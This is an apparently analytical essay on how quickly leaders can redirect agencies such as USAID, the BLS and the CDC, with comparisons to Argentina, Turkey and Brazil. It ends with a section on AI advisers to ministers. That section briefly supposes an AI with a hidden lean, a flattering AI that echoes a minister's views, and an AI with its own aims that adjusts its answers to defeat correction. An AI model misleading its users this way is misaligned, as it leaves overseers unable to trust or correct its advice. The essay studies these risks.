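On 24 January the State Department ordered existing foreign aid projects to stop, with exceptions for some emergency food aid and for military financing for Israel and Egypt, according to Roots of Development's *USAID Freeze Timeline*. World Vision's *EO Foreign Assistance Pause Timeline* (2025) records an email the next day in which a new senior official told all staff that the pause meant "a complete halt". On 27 January the administration put several dozen senior officials on leave, accusing them of trying to get around the order, which showed the remaining staff that they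 could be punished for resisting.

In February a team leader urged colleagues to refuse to comply with the stop-work order, according to Devex (2025). Refusing to act can block a leader who needs officials to do something, but it had little force here because Trump wanted the staff to do nothing. Clinics abroad could not carry on for long without American money, however loyal the staff in Washington were to them.

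On 4 February the administration announced it would put nearly all USAID staff on leave. A judge paused the plan for two weeks and then allowed it. On 26 February, hours before a court deadline to restart payments, the government cancelled thousands of awards. It still owed more than $1 billion for work done before the freeze (Michigan Public, 2025). On 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that 83 percent of the agency's programmes were cancelled. Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026) describes a memo of 28 March that eliminated all but about 15 positions, with dismissals to take effect on 1 July or 2 September. The agency closed on 1 July, a little over five months after the first order.

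According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by the Wisconsin Muslim Journal, abolishing USAID required Congress's approval. The Republican majority in Congress barely objected, and in July 2025 it cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid at Trump's request.

Courts reversed some of the administration's actions. The Supreme Court let stand an order to pay for finished work, and Leadership Now Project's *USAID Shutdown* notes that several courts found the closure probably unconstitutional. But an appeals court suspended one of the main rulings on the same day as the memo eliminating the jobs, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion that Congress had approved. A year later, a judge allowed 15 claims in a suit over the mass cancellations to go ahead (Dreid, 2026, *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*), but by then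 the agency no longer existed.

Five former USAID administrators from both parties protested, with little effect. Farmers had more success. The World Food Programme had received stop-work orders despite a waiver for emergency food, but it could resume purchases in February after an uproar from Republican members of Congress from farm states. Most people who depended on USAID lived abroad and couldn't vote in American elections, so Trump lost little support by closing it.

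### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes US employment and inflation figures, reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the numbers were false. The commissioner has a four-year term but no protection from dismissal.

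The jobs figures stayed bad after William Wiatrowski, a long-serving BLS official, became acting commissioner. The next report, on 5 September, showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss, the first in a single month since 2020. Smith points out in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* that the commissioner is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 staff. Career staff collect the data and finish the calculations before the commissioner sees them, so replacing the commissioner alone doesn't change the numbers.

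Trump's first choice for BLS commissioner was E. J. Antoni, chief economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Economists on the left and right objected to his partisanship and inexperience, and the White House withdrew him in September when it sensed that he lacked the votes. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015. Gurley and Ackerman report in *Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics agency whose chief he fired* that William Beach, who ran the bureau in Trump's first term, was "relieved". The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The bureau's reputation among economists influenced the choice of its new head without a court ruling.

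This is still a weak test of the bureau's strength, because Trump may have wanted to punish McEntarfer more than to obtain false figures. Neglect may also do damage that a political appointee couldn't do quickly. Smith reports that about a third of the bureau's leadership positions were empty in January 2026 and that the bureau had cut back data collection because it lacked resources.

A government that wants false statistics can get them quickly if it replaces officials below the head of the statistics office. In January 2007 Argentina's government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index. Days later the statistics institute published a monthly inflation rate of 1.1 percent, roughly half of what her team had calculated. Few people believed the official figures, though. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet and found inflation of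 about 20 percent a year from 2007 to 2011, when the official rate was about 8 percent. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013.

### Vaccine policy at the health agencies

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became US health secretary in February 2025. His department includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose recommendations determine which vaccines insurers and public programmes must cover. The CDC usually acts on the votes of its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts.

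On 27 May Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. The agency complied for pregnant women but left the decision for children to parents and doctors. On 9 June Kennedy dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory panel, and two days later he began appointing replacements. The new panel met that month and voted against using the preservative thimerosal in flu vaccines.

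The CDC itself took longer to change. Trump's first nominee for director, David Weldon, lacked the votes in the Senate. Trump dismissed his second, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, after less than a month in the job. Monarez said Kennedy had asked her to commit to dismissing experts and to approve new vaccine guidelines in advance, and that she had refused, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as director of the CDC* (2026). Kennedy then put his deputy, Jim O'Neill, in charge. The CDC lost more than 3,000 employees, over a quarter of its workforce, to layoffs and resignations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026).

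On 5 December Trump asked for a childhood vaccination schedule closer to those of other rich countries. On 5 January 2026 O'Neill cut the number of routine vaccinations from seventeen to eleven, without consulting even the panel Kennedy had chosen.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments to Kennedy's vaccine panel, the panel's main votes and the January schedule. A 1972 law requires advisory committees to have balanced membership. The Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that Murphy found Kennedy had skipped the usual screening and chosen some members who were "distinctly unqualified". The government appealed only against the ruling on appointments, so the old schedule remained in force.

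A court could restore the schedule because it is a published list. Murphy could not bring back the CDC's former staff, and parents who had already refused a vaccine did not necessarily change their minds. His ruling for the doctors also blocked the panel's new appointees without restoring its old members, which left it without a quorum. Government lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, complained that nobody could add a new vaccine to the schedule. The panel had cancelled two meetings by the appeal hearing on 6 October, where the chief judge said that Murphy's order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified.

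The American Academy of Pediatrics worked around the CDC by publishing its own vaccine schedule, and Kennedy replied that doctors who departed from the official list would lose some of their legal protection. In August 2026, Trump signed another order that pressed states to weaken vaccine requirements (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*). KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicted little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar moves and states were increasingly separating their policies from federal advice.

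The Senate also provided some protection. Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor who chairs the health committee, held talks with the department before he backed Erica Schwartz as CDC director. The department edited a claim about vaccines and autism on the CDC's website, apparently to get her through the committee, according to Owermohle and Dillinger (2026), in *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC's first official director in a year*. Schwartz had a long record of running vaccination programmes before she took the post.

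| Step | USAID | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Vaccine policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the head | Trump's appointees in charge from the start | Dismissed the same day; confirmed successor after a year | New panel began in 2 days; confirmed CDC director nearly a year after Monarez |
| Replacing or cowing staff | Dozens of senior staff on leave in 7 days, nearly everyone in about 5 weeks | No purge, but many posts empty | Over a quarter of CDC staff gone in about 18 months |
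| Changing decisions | 4 days to halt projects, 49 to cancel 83 percent of them | No sign of altered figures | 17 days to the new panel's first votes; 31 days to a new childhood schedule |
| Courts and outside resistance | Back pay and some food aid restored, but the closure stood | Senators and economists defeated the first nominee | Court suspended the schedule after 70 days and the panel after 9 months |

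### Why stopping is quicker than starting

An activity usually needs many people to do their part, so a leader can stop it by getting one of them to hold back. Suppose the minister wants the Bridge Inspectorate to weigh lorries on every bridge. A lawyer has to write the rule, a budget officer has to release the money, a buyer has to order the scales, and engineers, programmers and inspectors have to make the system work. If each of the six has an independent 90 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all six do is only 53 percent. A later minister who wants to end the scheme needs only one of them to stop work, and at least one almost certainly will.

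Hostile staff widen the gap. If each group has only a 50 percent chance of cooperating, the minister has a less than 2 percent chance of starting the scheme and a 98 percent chance of stopping it. In practice he can replace people who refuse, but this takes time, and a new scheme needs competent replacements.

Some parts of vaccine policy can be changed faster than others. Kennedy withdrew a recommendation with a single order. In August 2026 Trump gave health officials 90 days to produce a plan for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into separate shots. Nobody had sold the separate shots in the United States since 2009, so a company would have to agree to make them and the FDA would have to approve them. By early November officials were about to miss the deadline for even the plan, according to Mint's *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline*.

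Restarting a cancelled programme can be as slow as starting one. According to Techdirt, one of the cancelled USAID grants paid for a programme to detect the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living cattle. The fly reached south Texas in June 2026 for the first time in decades. It had been spreading north through Central America since 2023, so it might have arrived anyway. But nobody can rebuild a warning network in a week, because the people who ran it have found other jobs and local partners have less reason to trust the next contract.

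Courts also find it harder to stop many separate decisions than a single order. On 27 January 2025 the White House budget office froze a wide range of federal grants. A judge paused the freeze the next day, and the office withdrew its memo the day after that, according to a timeline by the accounting firm Aprio. Agencies then cancelled awards individually, citing a clause about awards that no longer served their priorities. A group of states sued in June 2025 and won in July 2026, after the cancellations had gone on for more than a year, according to Larson's *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*. Their suit didn't seek to restore grants that agencies had already cancelled, and The Daily Record's *Judge agrees with MD, 22 states that White House misused policy* (2026) notes that Maryland had lost nearly $25 million for improving its unemployment insurance system.

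Activities that continue unless somebody stops them are harder to end. Pension computers send payments every month, the jobs report follows a published calendar, and the Fed's interest rate stays where it is until the committee votes. Legislators can design a programme this way, for instance by funding it permanently instead of year by year. That protects it from a captured president, but it also makes it harder for an elected president to end a wasteful programme.

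### Comparing types of body

The times in this table are rough estimates for the United States unless another country is listed. They assume a determined leader who already has loyal candidates for the top jobs.

| Body | Leader's levers | Legal obstacles | Shortest realistic time (estimate) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local government | Federal money, lawsuits, federal agents | Separate elections; Washington can't order state officials to run its programmes | Months to squeeze a service that needs federal money; 2 to 4 years, through elections, for willing cooperation | States' own vaccine policies |
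| Courts | Filling vacancies, resisting orders, changing the law | Life tenure, Senate approval | Over 4 years; about 1 year with a compliant legislature and a weak constitution | Poland, 2015–16 |
| Central bank | Appointments, dismissal, public pressure | Fixed terms, for-cause protection | 1 to 4 years; under a month without protection | Cook; Turkey |
| Scientific regulators | New heads and advisers, layoffs, budgets | Required evidence, public comment, court review | Weeks to change advice; 1 to 2 years for a binding rule that survives in court | CDC vaccine panel |
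| Statistical offices | New heads, budgets, cancelled surveys | Fixed release dates, confidentiality laws | Days to falsify a figure or drop a survey; over a year to change figures without experts noticing | BLS; Argentina |
| Intelligence services | New heads, security clearances, secret orders | Surveillance laws, congressional committees | Days for a secret programme that the agency accepts; weeks to intimidate analysts | Wiretapping in 2001; dismissals in 2025 |
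| Prosecutors | Orders to drop or bring cases, dismissal | Grand juries, judges, trial juries | Days to drop or bring a charge; a year or more to win a weak case, if ever | Adams and Comey cases |
| Armed forces | Direct command, choice of commanders | Duty to refuse plainly illegal orders; Congress controls money | Hours for an order that officers consider lawful; no reliable estimate for an illegal one | Los Angeles; Brazil |
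| Grant-making agencies | Freezing payments, cancelling awards | Spending laws, grant conditions | Days to stop; 6 to 18 months for a new programme | USAID |

Courts are slow to redirect because their members change slowly. Recent US presidents have filled just over a quarter of the life-tenured federal judgeships in a four-year term. Poland's governing party moved much faster with the Constitutional Tribunal after winning the 2015 election. It refused to swear in judges the previous parliament had elected, declined to publish rulings it disliked, and had a friendly tribunal president in place after 13 months.

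Turkey's central bank shows how much the speed of redirection depends on whom the leader appoints. In July 2019 a new governor cut interest rates 19 days after Erdoğan dismissed his predecessor. Kavcıoğlu, a later governor, had criticized rate rises but waited six months before his first cut, perhaps because of the lira's fall.

A leader can redirect prosecutors quickly, even though their professional rules make them look independent. In February 2025 the US Justice Department ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The acting US attorney, Danielle Sassoon, resigned on 13 February rather than comply, and several colleagues also left. The department found other lawyers to sign a dismissal request, which it filed the next day. In April the judge dismissed the case permanently so that the government could not threaten Adams with reviving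 it.

Bringing a new charge took a little longer. On 19 September 2025 Erik Siebert, the US attorney in eastern Virginia, left under pressure after he resisted charging James Comey, a former FBI director. Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never prosecuted a case, replaced him, and a grand jury indicted Comey on 25 September. A judge dismissed the charges in November because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. Halligan had also charged New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and in December two grand juries refused to indict James again. A leader can therefore get an indictment within a week of replacing a prosecutor, which can frighten the person charged and leave them with large legal bills, but he can't count on a conviction.

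Intelligence services may be the easiest to redirect in secret. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to collect some Americans' international communications without warrants, and the agency began within days. In 2004 Justice Department officials, including James Comey, refused to certify part of the programme and prepared to resign, and Bush then changed it. The dispute was secret too, so nobody outside the small group who knew about the programme could have defended the officials. The public learned of the programme from the press in December 2005.

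Intelligence analysts are also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Trump had claimed the opposite to justify rapid deportations. About five weeks later the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said it was fighting politicised intelligence, but the dismissals may make other officials reluctant to contradict the president.

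### Powers that pass through few hands

Leaders can redirect some powers quickly because hardly anyone else has to agree. For example, Trump signed orders for new tariffs on 1 February 2025, citing emergencies over drugs and migration, and importers began paying the one on Chinese goods three days later. Customs officers only needed a new rate in their computers. They had no applications to assess or evidence to weigh, so their expertise gave them no leverage.

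Investors reacted faster than courts to Trump's tariffs. He announced much wider tariffs on 2 April 2025, US government bonds fell sharply, and on 9 April he paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The Supreme Court did not rule until 20 February 2026, when it held that the emergency law he had used doesn't authorise tariffs. By then, companies had been paying tariffs under that law for more than a year. On the day of the ruling, Trump imposed a new general tariff under a different law.

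A president can declare an emergency with one signature, gaining access to powers in more than a hundred statutes. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

The military also carries out orders fast, because its members train to obey quickly. On 7 June 2025 Trump took control of part of California's National Guard over the governor's objection, and the first soldiers were in Los Angeles the next day. A judge ruled the deployment unlawful on 12 June, but an appeals court suspended the ruling within hours. In Illinois a judge blocked a similar deployment in October, and in December the Supreme Court refused to lift the block. Nuclear forces are the extreme case, because a president needs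 nobody's consent to order a launch and the missiles could leave within minutes.

The powers a president can use alone matter more to someone trying to capture the government than most of the bodies in the table. A president might need years to change the Fed's interest-rate policy but could do as much economic damage with a tariff in a weekend. Slow agencies therefore offer limited protection unless Congress also narrows these powers or requires a second person to approve their use. Congress granted them partly because real emergencies can require action before a committee could agree, and requiring a second approval would also slow a president who had a good reason to act.

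### Bolsonaro's Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, clashed with scientists, governors, judges and some of his own appointees, so his term is a useful test of these estimates.

Early in his term, in July 2019, Bolsonaro accused INPE, the space institute that measures deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images, of publishing false data. Its director, Ricardo Galvão, lost his job within two weeks. INPE kept publishing, and in 2021 it reported the worst deforestation in 15 years. The report was dated 27 October, but the government released it only on 18 November, after the UN climate summit in Glasgow. As at the BLS, replacing the head did not change the figures, although the government could delay them.

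Environmental enforcement weakened much faster. In April 2020 Bolsonaro's government dismissed the head of enforcement at Ibama, the environmental agency, days after television showed its agents raiding illegal miners. A year later a new rule required a superior to approve fines, and hundreds of staff wrote that it had brought enforcement to a halt. The annual loss of Amazon forest rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. Ibama's staff had expertise, secure jobs and admirers abroad, but Bolsonaro wanted inaction, and he could get it by withholding approval.

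Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, got the health ministry to change its advice on Covid 34 days after he dismissed his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, on 16 April 2020. Mandetta's successor, Nelson Teich, resigned after less than a month. An army general, Eduardo Pazuello, took over, and on 20 May the ministry recommended the malaria drug chloroquine for mild cases, despite the lack of good evidence that it worked. In June the ministry stopped publishing the total number of Covid deaths. News organisations began their own count from state data, and a Supreme Court justice ordered the ministry to restore the figures, which it did within days.

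Other Brazilian bodies resisted President Bolsonaro. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that states and cities could impose their own Covid restrictions. São Paulo's governor, a rival of Bolsonaro's, ordered a Chinese vaccine that Bolsonaro had disparaged, and the drug regulator Anvisa, whose directors have fixed terms, approved it for emergency use in January 2021. Bolsonaro had chosen Anvisa's head, Admiral Antonio Barra Torres, but after the agency approved vaccines for young children, Barra Torres publicly challenged the president to prove or withdraw his insinuations of corruption.

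Most of this fits the estimates, but Brazil also had unusually assertive judges, and Bolsonaro had no reliable majority in Congress for much of his term. The same agencies might have yielded more to a president with a disciplined party.

The armed forces are the hardest to fit into any ranking. President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil replaced all three service commanders in March 2021, and by the end of 2022 he had chosen all three of the commanders then in office. After he lost the election that October, he discussed with them a decree to overturn the result. Although he had appointed them, the commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to support it. According to prosecutors, the navy's commander offered his troops in support. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

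## AI as a rival source of expertise for leaders

Leaders have long used outside advisers to avoid relying on their own officials, but a panel like Team B covered one subject and took months to report. A minister can now ask an AI system about every bridge in the country in an afternoon. How much this weakens the Bridge Inspectorate depends on how accurate the system is and whether it is biased.

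### The deference model with an AI adviser

In the original model, if the variance S is 4 and the inspectorate has a bias b of 1 towards closing too many bridges, the minister loses 4 by deciding alone and 1 by deferring to the inspectorate.

Suppose an AI system now gives him an estimate of the right number. It is correct on average but misses by a varying amount, and v is the variance of those misses. If he closes the number of bridges the AI recommends, his expected loss is v. He therefore overrules the inspectorate whenever

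b² > v

With v = 0.5, the inspectorate loses authority over a decision it used to make, because its squared lean of 1 is greater than v. It could previously lean by up to 2 and keep its authority, but now the limit is about 0.7. The inspectorate still knows more than the AI, since it knows the right number exactly, but the minister now needs that extra knowledge less.

The AI also makes it pointless for the minister to ask the inspectorate's opinion. Before, the inspectorate could credibly tell him whether the right number was below or above 18, because 18 split the possible numbers into two ranges, one 4 bridges wider than the other. The difference has to be four times the inspectorate's lean, or the inspectorate would gain by misreporting. If the AI leaves the minister thinking that every number within a certain range is equally likely, a variance of 0.5 makes that range about 2.4 bridges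 wide. That is too narrow to split into two parts whose widths differ by 4, so he learns nothing he can trust from his own engineers. Someone could therefore use the AI to isolate him from them without stopping them from speaking.

Now suppose the AI has a hidden lean of 1.5, so that on average it recommends closing 1.5 fewer bridges than he would want if he knew the facts. His true loss is 0.5 + 1.5² = 2.75, compared with 1 under the inspectorate. But he can't detect the lean from a single recommendation, so he believes the AI would halve his loss to 0.5. He therefore takes the decision away from the inspectorate, which nearly triples his loss.

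| Who decides | Loss the minister expects | His true loss |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate | 1 | 1 |
| The minister, with an AI that has no lean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The minister, with an AI that has a hidden lean of 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| The minister, with an AI that confirms his own guess of 20 | 0.5 | 4 |

The last row describes a flattering AI, which repeats the minister's own views back to him. He is no better informed, but it makes him confident enough to overrule people who know better.

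Comparing the AI's numbers with the inspectorate's doesn't solve the problem. On average, the inspectorate closes 1 too many and the AI recommends closing 1.5 too few, so the minister sees a gap of 2.5. If he trusts the AI, he concludes that the inspectorate closes 2.5 too many, which looks like an even better reason to overrule it.

A bias that the leader knows about does little harm, because he can correct for it. When he subtracted 1 from the inspectorate's figure, the inspectorate learned to add 2, but ordinary software doesn't adjust its answers to defeat a correction. An AI system with aims of its own might, and he would then face the same problem he had with the inspectorate, though the AI, unlike the inspectorate, has no bridges to inspect and no statute to obey.

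### AI against professional forecasters

Nobody has measured v for the decisions ministers make. The closest evidence comes from contests in which AI systems and people estimate the probability of future events.

Until recently, professional forecasters beat AI in forecasting contests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, gives the results of four quarterly contests on the platform Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The AI entrants scored between 9 and 20 points below the professionals, and only one of the four gaps was small enough to be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still rated professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

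In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had likely matched the best human forecasters on its own test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

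Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, objects to the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that the institute compares AI systems that improve every month with a human score from 2024. The people and the AI systems also answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the firm adds that its forecasters had to answer many questions in very little time. These objections make the July result less certain, but they don't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems competed over the same months.

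*The copier line* (Dominus 2026) raises a different doubt. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either. This matters for a minister because questions such as how many bridges to close have no market price.

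Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI firm, links AI's progress to its speed at research. He thinks AI judgement is still generally worse than human judgement, but an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files to answer a single question. An agency whose advantage is the patience to read everything is therefore more exposed to competition from AI than one whose advantage is judgement.

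Most of these contests test forecasts of what will happen, but a minister needs to know what would happen if he took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026 after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The staff expected it to improve gradually and thought it still trailed the best people.

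Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister. Collapses are probably more common in regions where the inspectorate has closed many bridges, because it closes bridges that are in bad condition. A forecaster could correctly predict more collapses after closures, and the minister could wrongly conclude that closures cause collapses. The institute is using a computer strategy game to test whether AI can distinguish what tends to follow a decision from what the decision causes. Researchers can replay the game from the same point with one decision changed.

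The evidence for AI is somewhat better on questions of cause. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the results of economics studies from descriptions written before the results were known. The predictions were much more accurate than assuming no effect or the average effect found in other papers. These are easy benchmarks, though, and an experienced economist in a ministry would probably beat them too. The forecasts were better when the study's description was longer, and a minister with a rough idea for a policy has no research protocol to give the model.

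### Professional documents and legal work

For written work, the best-known comparison is *GDPval* (2025), a study by OpenAI in which professionals from 44 occupations compared AI systems' work with that of human experts without being told which was which. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best system tested, was as good as or better than the experts' in 47.6 percent of tasks, compared with 12.4 percent for the much older GPT-4o. The judges could sometimes guess the author, since OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

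Current systems are much stronger, but researchers have partly stopped using professionals to judge them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) repeated the tasks with an AI judge. It also compared three AI judges and found that each pair agreed on only 72 to 77 percent of comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks current models against one another, with Claude Opus 5.5 first, so its scores don't show how often a model beats a human expert.

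An agency's work often has to be right in every detail, because one wrong figure or misquoted statute can lose a court case. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, met every criterion in 31 percent of attempts at a test on professional documents, up from 27 percent for its predecessor.

*GDPval* covers legal work, but its tasks include the relevant files and end when the document is finished. A government lawyer also has to find out what is missing from the file, predict how a particular court will react, and defend the document a year later. None of these tests measures those abilities, and none compares AI with the officials who advise ministers on policy.

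### Which kinds of expertise AI can replace

Of the inspectorate's three kinds of expertise, information is the most vulnerable to competition from AI when it has already been written down. Although an AI system can't report a crack that nobody has measured, it can read twenty years of maintenance records, traffic counts and contractors' invoices, so the minister no longer needs the inspectorate to summarise them.

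AI might also weaken the protection that complexity gives agencies. Callander's minister couldn't tell which steps of a forty-step bridge repair plan he could safely drop. He could now ask an AI system what would happen without step twelve. But AI has its worst record on conditional questions like this one, so for now, relying on the answer would put the bridge at real risk.

Legal and procedural knowledge is probably the easiest expertise for a leader to get from AI. Statutes and judgments are public, and he usually needs a draft order with reasons attached. When researchers tested AI legal research tools in 2024, the tools gave false or unsupported answers in about 17 to 33 percent of cases, but those tools are now old. Like loyal aides, AI legal help is most useful to a leader when he wants to stop something.

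Know-how is the hardest kind of agency expertise for leaders to replace with AI. An AI adviser can describe how to close a main road overnight, but the minister still needs people who will put out the barriers and who know which ambulance routes are wrong on the map. This changes if AI does the agency's own work instead of advising its minister.

### How leaders use AI advice

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a business newspaper that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat "quite often", if only for a second opinion. PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* quotes examples of his questions, such as what other countries had done and whether his government should do the opposite. According to Telegraf.news' *Премьер-министра Швеции обвинили в том, что он «поддался ИИ-психозу»*, his spokesman said that Kristersson entered no security-sensitive information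 and wanted only a general assessment. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, objected that such systems only reflect the views of the people who built them, which in the model's terms is a hidden lean.

Britain has better records, because journalists can request them. Peter Kyle, technology secretary until September 2025, asked ChatGPT why small firms were slow to adopt AI and received a list of ten obstacles. He also asked it which podcasts he should appear on and what antimatter was, according to Zimo's *Britanski državni tajnik za tehnologiju koristi ChatGPT*, a Croatian report on documents that *New Scientist* obtained. His civil servants could have answered the question about small firms, so this is a small example of a minister bypassing his officials for a policy briefing.

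Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that neither his successor as technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial work since taking office. Both use AI privately, and Narayan has used ChatGPT for background research. A minister's private reading is hard to separate from official work, so the official answer probably understates AI's influence. In November 2026 a newspaper photographed an aide to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT for comments on a draft speech. LBC understood that Burnham didn't use the suggestions (*Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs*).

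*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that Mantic, a British company that builds AI forecasters, has worked for the British government, but the article doesn't describe the work.

Albania's government has made much larger claims. In March 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, said he hoped that by the end of 2026 a system would be ready in which AI did about 95 percent of the procurement process without human contact (Java News' *Rama*). In September 2025 he presented Diella, an AI avatar, as the minister responsible for public contracts. In a speech to parliament, the avatar said that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour.

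Rama also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella (El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026)). MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* confirms that procurement would not be left to Diella alone. By March 2026 Rama was giving 2027 as the date for AI-based procurement (NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026)). The economy minister was aiming for the autumn of the following year, according to a notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In November 2026 Rama said that work on the new system was beginning, and that AI would be used to analyse risk and prepare documents (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). Diella was to present the reform at the launch in a video message (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

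Fourteen months after the appointment, Diella, the world's first AI "minister", had a publicity role and a planned clerical one. Anti-corruption prosecutors had put the director of the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. Nobody has shown that they tampered with the avatar. But if Diella started scoring bids, whoever maintained the software could favour a company without leaving the kind of trail that a bribed official leaves.

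None of these reports describes a leader overruling an agency because of an AI system's advice. They cover only what leaders admitted, what a records request turned up and what a photographer happened to see, so such cases may have gone unreported.

### *The Chancellor Trap*

A leader might keep the final say on everything and still lose control. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that power moves to whoever chooses the documents the leader sees and writes the first draft of his decisions. Checking a polished draft takes nearly as much work as writing it, so a busy leader signs it without checking. He keeps the formal authority and the blame, but the real choices happen earlier, in the software that searches the files, ranks what it finds and drafts the answer. Niu uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between what the leader approves and what he could check.

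Niu builds the argument on three episodes from imperial China, each of which illustrates a different way for the middle layer to gain power.

In 207 BC, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked whether he was mistaken, but some officials agreed with Zhao Gao, who later punished those who had said it was a deer. Niu compares this to the way companies train language models on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with the user. The analogy is poor because Zhao Gao frightened officials into supporting him against the emperor, whereas a flattering chatbot agrees with its user without threatening anyone. Its flattery leaves a leader trapped in his own opinions, as in the last row of the table above, but doesn't shift power to anyone else.

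The Tang case fits much better. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, emperors found the civil service too slow for military business and sent orders through palace eunuchs instead. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, so a famine report could arrive after he had approved a campaign, too late to affect his decision. They were the ruler's own way around the civil service, as an AI adviser would be. However, they also commanded the palace armies and went on to choose several emperors. Control of the documents began their rise to power, but it doesn't by itself explain why no emperor could get rid of them.

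The Ming founder abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 so that he could rule directly, but he then had too much paperwork. Secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved it in red ink. According to the official history that Niu quotes, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Yet the most powerful secretary, Zhang Juzheng, governed mainly while the Wanli emperor was a boy. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his honours and confiscated his family's property. Later Wanli left many documents unanswered and many posts empty. He could halt his government this way, but he couldn't easily change what it did.

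Chinese history also has a counterexample. In the eighteenth century the Yongzheng emperor had officials across the country write to him secretly, and he answered them in his own hand. He could compare their reports with one another and with what his ministers told him. This extra channel strengthened him because he read the letters himself and they came from many people. An AI system that summarised such letters for a ruler would remove both advantages.

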